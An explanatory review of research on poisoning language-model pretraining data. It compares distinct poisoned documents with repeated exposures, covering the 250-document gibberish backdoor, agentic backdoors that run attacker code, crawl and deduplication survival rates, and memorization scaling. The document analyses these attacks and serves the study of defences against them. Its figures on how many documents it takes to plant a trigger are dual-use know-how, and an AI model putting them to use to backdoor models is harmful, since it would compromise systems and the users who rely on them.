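# Repeated exposures versus distinct poisoned documents in language model pretraining

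## What counts as one poisoned document

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. To attack a large language model, the attacker typically puts text on the web and hopes that a developer will collect it and that training on it will change the model's behavior. Researchers judge how practical the attack is by how much poisoned text it takes, measured as a number of documents or a percentage of the training data. Neither figure shows whether the attacker needs many different documents or only one that the model trains on many times.

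### Pretraining, poisoning and backdoors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, the corpus. The training software compares these predictions with the actual tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. It makes one adjustment, called a gradient step, for each batch of text that the model processes together. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model used batches of 4 million tokens, so the epoch took roughly 1.5 million gradient steps. A thousand-token document would be 1/4,000 of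 one such batch.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes models pretrained on four kinds of poison. Three were backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, is present. The triggered behaviour is called the payload, and here the payloads were gibberish, repetition of a private prompt, and compliance with harmful requests. The fourth kind, belief manipulation, had no trigger. It taught the model to prefer one product to another, or to get a fact wrong (such as saying that Europe is larger than Africa), so it could affect anyone who asked. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists backdoor poisoning separately from data poisoning in general.

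Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts that produce the payload. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They also tested prompts with no trigger and prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger, since a backdoor that activates at random is easy to notice. For a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, they measured the rise in perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability.

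### Four counts

Souly and colleagues also reported the best-known number in the field, 250 poisoned documents. A number like that could refer to texts the attacker publishes, documents left after deduplication (the removal of repeated text), exposures during training, or, after a conversion, poisoned tokens.

Most of what an attacker publishes never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulated insertions to estimate the losses for comments under web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those passed the developer's filters. Multiplying these rates gives an inclusion probability *p* of about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants *n* documents in the corpus must try *n/p* pages. For 250 documents, that is about 190,000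 attempts. Nearly all of them fail because the page takes no comments, so the attacker would actually post only about 6,300. The number of "texts published" could therefore mean either attempts or posted comments, which differ by a factor of about thirty.

Many of the texts that a crawler collects are copies. *Olmo 3* attributes duplicates to repeated crawls of the same site, near-copies on different pages, and boilerplate. Removing them cut its web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. How much poison deduplication removes depends on how the attacker made it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open corpora, for the output of tools that people deploy against AI companies. It found 14 captures from a service that writes new poison for every request, all of them different. It also found 179 captures from a home-made crawler trap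 that served a small pool of pages under many addresses. These contained only 55 distinct documents, one of which appeared under 13 addresses.

According to *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), many data pipelines leave enough near-duplicates in place to give common documents extra weight. Reported duplicate counts can also be ambiguous. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 139 million documents with duplicates in The Pile, a widely used corpus, grouped into 64.6 million clusters. Either figure could be reported as the number of duplicates.

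An exposure occurs each time a training step processes a given text. The number of exposures often equals the number of copies times the number of epochs. But *Olmo 3* removed duplicates and then repeated the best pages up to seven times within one nominal epoch. One surviving copy can therefore produce seven exposures, or none if the page scores badly.

Exposures also differ from gradient steps, because two exposures in the same batch share a step. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned samples when each poisoned batch held more of them, and they suspect that the number of successive steps on poisoned data matters. Poisoned documents scattered at random rarely share a batch. With 250 of them spread over 1.5 million steps, the chance that any two do is about 2%.

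Poisoned tokens are the easiest unit to count but the most misleading, because a token rate does not distinguish one text repeated a thousand times from a thousand different texts. Zhang and colleagues set their main budget at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000, or 0.00016% of the training data of their largest model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) also uses a token rate, though it measures the loss of general quality rather than a planted behaviour.

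Graf and colleagues drew the poison for each run from 40 short question-and-answer pairs, so even a low poisoning rate meant heavy repetition. At a rate of 0.1%, their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on about 52 billion tokens, saw some 52 million tokens of poison. If a pair is about 50 tokens long, the model saw each one around 26,000 times. Zhang and colleagues' belief poison was more varied, with 40 prompts for each of 100 comparisons, but 4,000 short dialogues still have to repeat hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens. Neither experiment studied repetition, and their poisoning rates can't be converted into numbers of distinct documents.

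### One page, six exposures

Suppose an attacker publishes a single 400-token page and five web crawls capture it, which is an ordinary number of captures. *CCAligned* (2019) combined 68 Common Crawl snapshots holding 169.4 billion documents, and keeping one per address left 29.6 billion, an average of 5.7 captures each. The archive has kept growing, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026, with 194.9 billion captures.

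The developer's filters reject two of the five captures. The developer removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so the other three copies stay in the corpus. Training then runs for two epochs, which gives one text, three copies and six exposures. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows vary one or two details.

| Case | Distinct documents | Copies in corpus | Epochs | Exposures | Poisoned tokens processed |
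|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, kept from three crawls | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2,400 |
| The same page, deduplicated across crawls | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 800 |
| Three different pages, kept once each | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2,400 |
| Six different pages, kept once each | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2,400 |

These repeats can build up unintentionally. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) simulated the worst case, a hundred identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. In a random sample of 350 billion tokens, under 2% of the total, many documents would repeat, some up to eight times.

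### How alike two poisons can be

Two pages can be partly the same, though the table treats them as either the same or different. Exact duplicates are identical token for token. Near-duplicates share most of their wording, like an article that appears on two sites with different headers, or the templated texts that *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) mentions, such as licences in which only the names change. Repeated crawling produces both kinds because, as *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) notes, a page may change slightly between visits. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that most clusters of near-duplicates in C4, a filtered web corpus, were pairs, but one had 250,933 members.

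Whether a document counts as a near-duplicate or a different document depends on the settings of the deduplication software. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical sequence of exact matching, approximate matching and token-by-token comparison, and the model's developers accept that they will delete some documents wrongly. The Japanese corpus used settings that catch most pairs with 90% overlap, while *Olmo 3* aimed at 75% for its collection of academic papers. The same two poisoned documents could therefore count as one in one corpus and as two in another.

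A paraphrase says the same thing in largely different words. The attacker may not have written every paraphrase of a poison in a corpus, because some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of belief-manipulation claims survived such rewriting, whereas gibberish poisons lost their effect.

Distinct documents that share only the trigger and payload are at the far end of the scale. Souly and colleagues' gibberish poisons are an example. Each is an extract from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then newly generated random tokens, so any two have almost no wording in common apart from the trigger. They are not paraphrases either, since gibberish has no message to restate.

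A harder case is one identical passage inside many different host pages, such as the same comment under a thousand articles. The pages are distinct documents, but the passage is an exact duplicate. Graf and colleagues found that a document-level deduplication filter made no difference to the survival of comments inserted into pages. Some developers also look for repeated passages inside documents, as *Olmo 3* does, and would count the thousand comments as copies. The model predicts the same tokens each time, but after different preceding text. A useful account of such an attack therefore gives both the number of distinct passages and the number of distinct host pages.

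### The question, and three things an attacker might want

Let *E* be the total number of exposures to poisoned text and *D* the number of distinct poisoned documents, so the model sees each document *E/D* times on average. The question is whether and how the attack's effectiveness changes as *D* rises from 1 to *E* with *E* fixed. A fair test would also hold constant the length of the texts, the model, the clean data and the spacing of the poison through training. In the table, the relevant comparison is between the one page seen six times and the six pages seen once each.

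Whether repeated copies of a poisoned document work as well as distinct ones matters to a defender. If only the number of exposures counts, an attacker can copy one document instead of writing many, and deduplication removes most of the benefit. If variety counts for more, three copies of a page that get past deduplication are less of a concern than they appear, and the main threat is an attacker who can generate many different documents.

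The answer may also depend on what the attacker wants. One aim is to make the model recite a particular text word for word. Repetition helps with this. The data-selection survey summarizes the evidence that a model memorizes a text more thoroughly the more often it appears, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. Spreading the same exposures over six wordings should make it harder for the model to recite any one of them.

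A backdoor has to work in contexts that the attacker did not write, so Souly and colleagues tested theirs on openings from documents they had kept out of the poison. A model that had merely memorized one poisoned page might produce the payload only after that page's opening. Training on the trigger in many settings should make a model more likely to connect the payload with the trigger itself. This is a reason to expect variety to help, but it needs to be tested by experiment.

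An attack that changes a belief or preference has no trigger to isolate, so the test is whether the bias carries over to newly worded questions. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to two opposite answers on 20 pairs it had not trained on. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, the share of cases favouring the attacker's choice rose from 52.5% to 71.5% at the 0.1% rate. So a set of only 40 texts, repeated heavily, can shift answers to unfamiliar questions. But these texts praised the same company on different grounds, such as safety, cost and comfort, and the experiment doesn't show whether one of them, repeated forty times as often, would have had as large an effect.

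## The 250-document result and what it leaves untested

### From a percentage to a count

Until late 2025, researchers usually stated the size of a pretraining attack as a percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on data in which 0.1% of the tokens were poison. They then put each model through post-training, the shorter stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and three of the four attacks survived. Models with the gibberish backdoor still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The exception was the backdoor for harmful requests, whose trigger made replies incoherent but not consistently less safe, as measured by a safety classifier.

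Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%. However, all their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. These runs therefore can't show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned tokens or on their number. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned tokens for larger models if the share matters, but not if the number does.

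### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the poison's share of the data from the effect of the number of poisoned documents by increasing the clean data while keeping that number fixed. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

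Souly and colleagues tried to install the gibberish backdoor in all 72 models and tested it on 300 document openings. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the average rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of those in the largest model's. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

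The minimum number of poisoned documents for each model could be anywhere between 100 and 250, because Souly and colleagues tried only three doses. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the experiment, published charts that narrow the range a little by plotting the effect against the number of poisoned documents seen so far. In the two largest models, the effect starts to rise sharply after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the smallest, it does so after about 150 to 250, whether the model trained on half, standard or double data. The smallest model also ended with the weakest effect at 250 documents, a rise of about 240 compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. So the required number varied by perhaps a factor of two, while training data varied by a factor of more than forty.

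### One exposure each

Each poison began with ordinary text from The Pile, of a random length up to 1,000 characters. The gibberish after the trigger was 400 to 900 tokens long, sampled afresh for each document from a vocabulary of about 200,000. The chance that the gibberish in two poisons starts with even the same two tokens is about one in 40 billion, so no ordinary deduplication method would treat them as copies.

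The models also appear to have seen each poisoned document only once. Souly and colleagues describe no reuse of poisons in these runs, and in Anthropic's charts the curves for 250 poisons end when the model has seen 250, as they would after a single pass over the data. The number of poisoned documents therefore equaled the number of distinct ones, the number of exposures and, almost exactly, the number of gradient steps on poisoned text.

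Repeating one document would have been an awkward test of a gibberish backdoor anyway, because a model that trains on the same random string 250 times may memorize it and recite it after the trigger instead of learning to produce noise. A second model used to score the output would assign a very low probability to either result. Zhang and colleagues also used a different random string in every reply, so the evidence on gibberish backdoors in both experiments comes from highly varied payloads.

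### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Souly and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. Pythia's developers had published its intermediate versions, so the team could resume pretraining from the halfway point rather than start from scratch. Each poison was an extract of ordinary text with the trigger at a random position, followed by 300 tokens translated into German. They trained for 300 steps at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, or roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned extracts. Attack success again followed the number of poisons seen and not the rate, except that the attack needed more poisons when they were packed tightly into batches.

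They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also trained the language switch into GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. According to a curve they fitted to the results, the required number barely rises with dataset size, growing only with the logarithm of its logarithm.

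The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters, made much more difference. In the smallest of these datasets, the number of poisons needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 when Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold. So although they found that the number barely depends on the amount of clean data, it can depend heavily on other training settings.

Adding clean data can also strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A second model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists, all in response to requests from a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, even after more passes over the same lists. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that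 mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that the model needs examples without the trigger before it can connect the behaviour with the trigger. A pretraining corpus already contains a lot of text without the trigger, which may be why Souly and colleagues saw no such effect.

The experiments of Souly and colleagues differ in how sure one can be that no poison came up twice:

| Experiment | What differs between poisons | Did any poison recur? |
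|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, from scratch | Opening text and all of the gibberish | No sign of it |
| Language switch, Pythia | Surrounding text, trigger position, translated passage | Unstated |
| Harmful requests, Llama and GPT-3.5 | Question and answer | Possibly, since all poisons came from a pool of at most 2,000 questions |
| Language switch, GPT-3.5 | Question and answer | No: one epoch, sampled without replacement |

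None of these experiments repeated poisons on purpose, or compared a repeated set with a varied one of the same total size.

### What "250" can mean

In all 72 models, the number of distinct documents *D* equaled the number of total exposures *E*, at 100, 250 or 500. If success depends only on *E*, one document seen 250 times should work as well as 250 documents seen once each. If it depends only on *D*, one document should fail however often it is repeated. Success could also depend on both, for example on the square root of *DE*, in which case one document would need 62,500 exposures to match 250 documents seen once each. All three rules make the same prediction when every document is seen exactly once, so the results from these models can't distinguish between them.

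The results support the narrower claim that 250 distinct documents of this kind, seen once each, are enough to create a gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that their share of the corpus matters very little.

The number of poisoned tokens rose with the number of documents, so these runs don't show which of the two matters. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, about twice as many as the recipe suggests, probably because the models' tokenizer splits random strings into more pieces than the tokenizer that generated them. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page bigger. A page with all 420,000 poisoned tokens would count as one document in a crawl, but training software cuts long texts into sequences, and at 4,096 tokens per sequence the page would fill about a hundred of them. Souly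 and colleagues didn't test whether such a page would have the same effect as 250 separate documents.

Later work has nevertheless used 250 as if it applied to any kind of document. Graf and colleagues used it as the target for an attacker who posts comments under web pages. An attacker who posted the same comment everywhere would place 250 copies of one passage in different host pages. If the comment were 50 tokens long, the copies would hold 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the number Souly and colleagues used. So 250 is the right target for this attacker only if copies count as much as distinct documents and length hardly matters.

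### A harder behaviour

Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data, because that behaviour is more complex and frontier models are much larger. Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that the number needed depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) carried out 161 runs training an agent, a model that acts through software tools, to leak a user's credentials. They too found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share did not, but no run with fewer than 750 produced a backdoor.

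The closest test in pretraining came in October 2026, when Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned data (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. The payload was a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine. One version of the backdoor was triggered by a rare string of symbols, identical in every poisoned document. The other had an "ordinary-string" trigger, which was any file path containing a certain company's name.

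Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one attempt contained the payload. By this lenient measure, the highest success rate they report after the full pipeline is 92.7%, which corresponds to a 50.9% success rate for single attempts.

The table shows their results after all post-training, for poisons that state the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose. The token counts and the last row's document count are calculated from the poisoning rates they report.

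| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Rare-string trigger | Ordinary-string trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0% (0.6B), 0% (1.7B) | 0% (0.6B), 0% (1.7B), 0% (4B) |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.1% (0.6B), 1.4% (4B) | 0% (0.6B), 0% (1.7B) |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6% (0.6B), 20.8% (1.7B), 0.8% (4B) | No runs |
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 2.1% (0.6B), 4.0% (1.7B), 10.5% (4B) | 13.1% (0.6B), 51.9% (1.7B), 92.7% (4B) |

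All five runs with 250 documents failed completely. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Souly and colleagues, because these documents average only about 200 tokens. The closest match to their 250 documents in total tokens is the second row, with 2,500 documents, where no result exceeds 1.4%. So the 250-document figure doesn't hold for this behaviour, whether one counts documents or tokens.

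The harder payload may not be the only reason. Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training, which can remove a backdoor, while Souly and colleagues measured their main result before it. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the German backdoor almost disappeared. Zhang and colleagues' results are a fairer comparison, since their gibberish backdoor survived post-training with a million poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned tokens, but their rare-string backdoor worked on fewer than 1% of prompts in two of the three models they tried.

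The third model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 20.8%, but that figure comes from a single run, as does everything above the last row of the table. With about ten times as many poisoned documents and a higher poisoning rate, the same size of model averaged 4.0% over three seeds, and none exceeded 9.4%. Less poison is unlikely to work better, so chance probably explains much of the difference. Results also varied widely between seeds with the ordinary-string trigger, where the same model's three runs averaged 51.9% but ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. These results are good evidence that 250 documents are too few for this attack, but they don't show how many would be enough.

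At the highest dose, attack success also rose with each increase in model size for both triggers, whereas the number of poisoned documents needed for the gibberish attack changed little across a wider range of sizes. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

### Variety that nobody took away

Hu and colleagues deliberately varied their poisoned documents. A language model listed 20 technical domains, 500 topics in each and 50 styles, such as a changelog or a forum answer, then wrote each document from one topic and one style. That gives 500,000 combinations, which is also the number of 200-token documents that fit in their largest budget. Training lasted one epoch, so the agents, like the 72 models with the gibberish backdoor, seem to have trained on each poisoned document once.

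Hu and colleagues varied the poisoned documents so that the backdoor would work in situations the documents didn't cover. It is plausible that variety helps with this, but they didn't test it by running a version with fewer topics or styles and the same number of tokens. Their smaller doses reduced both the number of distinct documents and the number of exposures, so either reduction could explain a weaker effect. In their discussion, they say only that the findings may shed light on how the diversity of the surrounding text affects this kind of learning.

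Two of their comparisons come close to addressing the question. The first compares poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as the ones in the table did, with documents that demonstrated it. Each demonstration was an invented conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-string trigger, stating the rule gave 92.7% and demonstrating it gave 3.2%. These are averages over three seeds, with ranges of 87.9% to 96.7% for statements and 1.4% to 5.9% for demonstrations.

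Hu and colleagues think that demonstrations teach a response pattern, which clean post-training easily overwrites, while statements teach something more like a fact, which post-training never corrects. But the statements may also have been more varied. The demonstrations used only 20 styles, which gives 200,000 combinations of topic and style, compared with 500,000 for the statements. If each combination produced one document, there were two and a half times as many distinct statement documents for the same number of tokens. This probably can't explain such a wide gap, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text's form.

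The second comparison concerns the file paths. After the first stage of post-training, the same model produced the payload on 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisons and on 92.0% of prompts with paths that no poison had contained. It had evidently learned the general kind of path rather than a list of examples. Exposure to many different paths may well have made this possible, but no model was trained on a single path for comparison. The rare string, which never varied, triggered the payload on only 10.5% of prompts. That isn't a clean test of variety either, because the test prompts differed. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural, and Hu and colleagues had excluded such requests from the rare-string prompts.

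A direct test would keep the 100 million poisoned tokens but draw them from, say, 500 documents, each repeated a thousand times. Hu and colleagues pretrained the 4-billion-parameter model in four and a half days on 16 GPUs, so a team like theirs could easily do one such run.

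## Exact copies and verbatim memorization

Nobody seems to have published a run like that. But privacy and copyright researchers have measured for years how repeated text affects models, to learn when a model will reproduce a private address or a page of a novel, and they have found that copies have a strong effect. Whether this applies to poisoning depends on how similar a backdoor is to a memorized passage.

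### Testing for memorization

The usual test for verbatim memorization is to prompt the model with the opening of a passage from its training data and compare its continuation with the original. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a widely used definition. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* followed by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with *p* using greedy decoding, which means choosing the most probable token at every step.

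A match may not be due to memorization, because a model that predicts English well will sometimes complete a sentence it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from entries written after its training cutoff. The model produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.5% of the old passages and 1.8% of the new ones. Ordinary prediction could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. When the test required 50 correct tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the old passages and almost none of the new ones.

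Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives to comparable text that it can't have seen. A fixed procedure must also produce the text within a realistic number of attempts *n*, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* for some small *δ*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

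Many texts leave a clear trace in a model that will practically never recite them. For Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was more probable than anything in a later novel by the same author, but the model would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts.

Exact-match results can also be hard to reproduce. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had listed as extractable from the Pythia models. They suspect that small numerical differences between computers caused the mismatch.

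### How recitation grows with copies

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on text from The Pile, its training corpus. They grouped sequences by length and by number of copies (6 to 8, for example, or 724 to 861), and drew 1,000 for each combination. They prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence, and counted a success if it produced those 50 exactly.

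The share of sequences that the models recited rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each tenfold increase in copies added roughly the same number of percentage points. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model recited 53.6% of sequences that had 100 copies. A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points. The largest model recited 33% of the test sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. GPT-2, which had trained on different data, completed only about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the successes came from memory.

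Attempts to replicate the effect of copies on other models gave less tidy results. T5, a family of models that learn by filling gaps in text, did better on sequences with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196. This happened because the less frequent group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict. Using copies that already exist on the web has this weakness because heavily copied texts differ from other texts in many ways, and some may be easier to memorize for reasons unrelated to repetition.

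In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text without prompts from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character string from the training data appeared. A string with ten copies in the training data appeared on average about a thousand times as often as a string with one. A model that reproduced its training data at random would generate it only ten times as often. The real models generated every string less often than such a model would, but the shortfall was much greater for rare strings.

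Training for more epochs had a weaker effect than adding copies. In the smallest model, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the expected number of recitations, whatever the number of copies. If recitation grew with the cube of the number of copies, as the thousandfold figure suggests, doubling the copies would multiply it by eight.

### Why both curves can be right

The two results can look contradictory because log-linear growth is slower than proportional growth, while Kandpal and colleagues found growth much faster than proportional. Under log-linear growth, going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100.

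The results differ because the two papers measured different quantities. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of texts that pass a yes-or-no test, which is roughly *a* + *b* log₁₀ *d* for *d* copies and can't exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a text appears when a model writes freely, which is roughly *cd*³ if a single power law covers the whole range. This frequency can rise a thousandfold, from one in a trillion to one in a billion, while the text still fails the yes-or-no test.

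One process could produce both curves. Suppose that ten times as many copies make any text a thousand times as probable, but that some texts are much harder to memorize than others, so that after a single copy their probabilities are spread evenly over fifteen orders of magnitude, up to one half. Suppose also that a text passes the prompted test once its probability exceeds one half. (Any such text would pass, because each of its tokens must then be the most probable one.) Each tenfold increase in copies raises every text's probability by three orders of magnitude, which takes another fifth of the texts past the threshold. The share that passes therefore rises by 20 percentage points per tenfold increase, although the probability of each text grows with the cube of its number of copies.

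The best way for an attacker to use a limited number of exposures depends on the measure. By the free-writing measure, ten exposures to one text produce a hundred times as much recitation as one exposure to each of ten texts. By the prompted test, splitting the exposures between texts eventually works better than repeating one text. A model that recites 53.6% of texts with 100 copies each will recite an average of 1.07 out of two such texts, but it can recite at most one if a single text has all 200 copies.

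### The Hubble models

Testing whether copies themselves cause memorization requires choosing at random which texts get copied, as Wei, Godbole and colleagues did in *Hubble* (2025). They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens, each with and without a set of inserted texts, for a total of eight models. The inserted texts included passages from books, invented biographies, chats and benchmark questions. Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the corpus. The team removed existing documents that matched the inserted texts so that these counts would be accurate. Training covered each corpus once, so the number of copies was also the number of exposures.

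Both corpora contained the same 79.9 million tokens of inserted text, which made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. A text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 training steps with the smaller corpus and once every 15,000 with the larger.

With the same number of copies in each corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the larger corpus than from the smaller one on nearly every test, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. In the smaller corpus, one copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing personal detail almost 100% of the time when prompted with the rest of the biography.

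For the larger corpus, they report how well an observer could tell inserted texts from texts they had left out. The observer sees one of each and picks the one the model rates as more probable, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
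| 1 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.6% | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Memorization rises from almost undetectable with a single copy to unmistakable with 256, and most of the increase occurs between 4 and 64 copies. The smaller model needs roughly four times as many copies as the larger one to reach a similar score.

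Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. The direction of the effect is clear, but the experiment can't establish that only this ratio matters. If only the ratio mattered, 80 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as 16 in the smaller one, but no two of the copy counts they used differ by exactly a factor of five.

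Eichin and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could produce dilution. For a range of Pythia models, they estimated whether training on other text moved the parameters towards reciting a given sequence or away from it. For memorized sequences that occurred more than five times, the other text moved the parameters away from recitation from early in training onwards. Later copies apparently had to reverse this effect, and a larger corpus puts more text between copies. For memorized sequences that occurred five times or fewer, the other text had almost no effect on average. The evidence is limited, since they studied 32 sequences of each kind and simulated training steps from saved versions of the models.

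### Dilution and the fixed number of poisons

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisons were enough at every size they tried. If poisons behaved like the texts in *Hubble*, an attacker would need more of them in a larger corpus. Several differences between the experiments could account for the discrepancy.

In the main series of poisoned models, larger models were trained on larger datasets. Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text, as the table shows. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found the same with random strings of 100 binary digits. Such strings have no structure, so the larger models' advantage can't come only from modeling language better.

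Models also memorized a new set of strings faster after training on an earlier set, and the largest one-layer model learned some new strings from a single presentation. Rarer strings needed fewer presentations, because the model usually memorized them later in training, when it had become better at the task. In the 12-layer models, a string ten times as rare needed only about a fifth as many presentations. These models were very small and trained only on random digits, so the figures may not apply to language models.

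Eichin and colleagues found that larger Pythia models forgot less but did not memorize faster, contrary to other findings. Either faster memorization or less forgetting would help to offset a larger corpus. Backdoors also seem to work better in larger models. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose developers planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. The triggers worked in over 89% of tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and over 98% on the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters.

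Model size can't be the whole explanation, though. Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed model size, nearly as wide a range as the fivefold one in *Hubble*, and the same 250 documents still worked.

Some dilution may have gone undetected. With 250 documents, Souly and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity more than four times their threshold for success, so the effect could have weakened considerably and still counted as a success. Dilution would also be hard to see in the table at 256 copies, where both models score about 100% even in the larger corpus. It should be easiest to see when the number of copies or poisoned documents is barely enough to work. The runs with 100 poisoned documents all failed, so they can't be used to compare corpora either. The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, although telling two texts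 apart is a much easier test than making a model produce gibberish.

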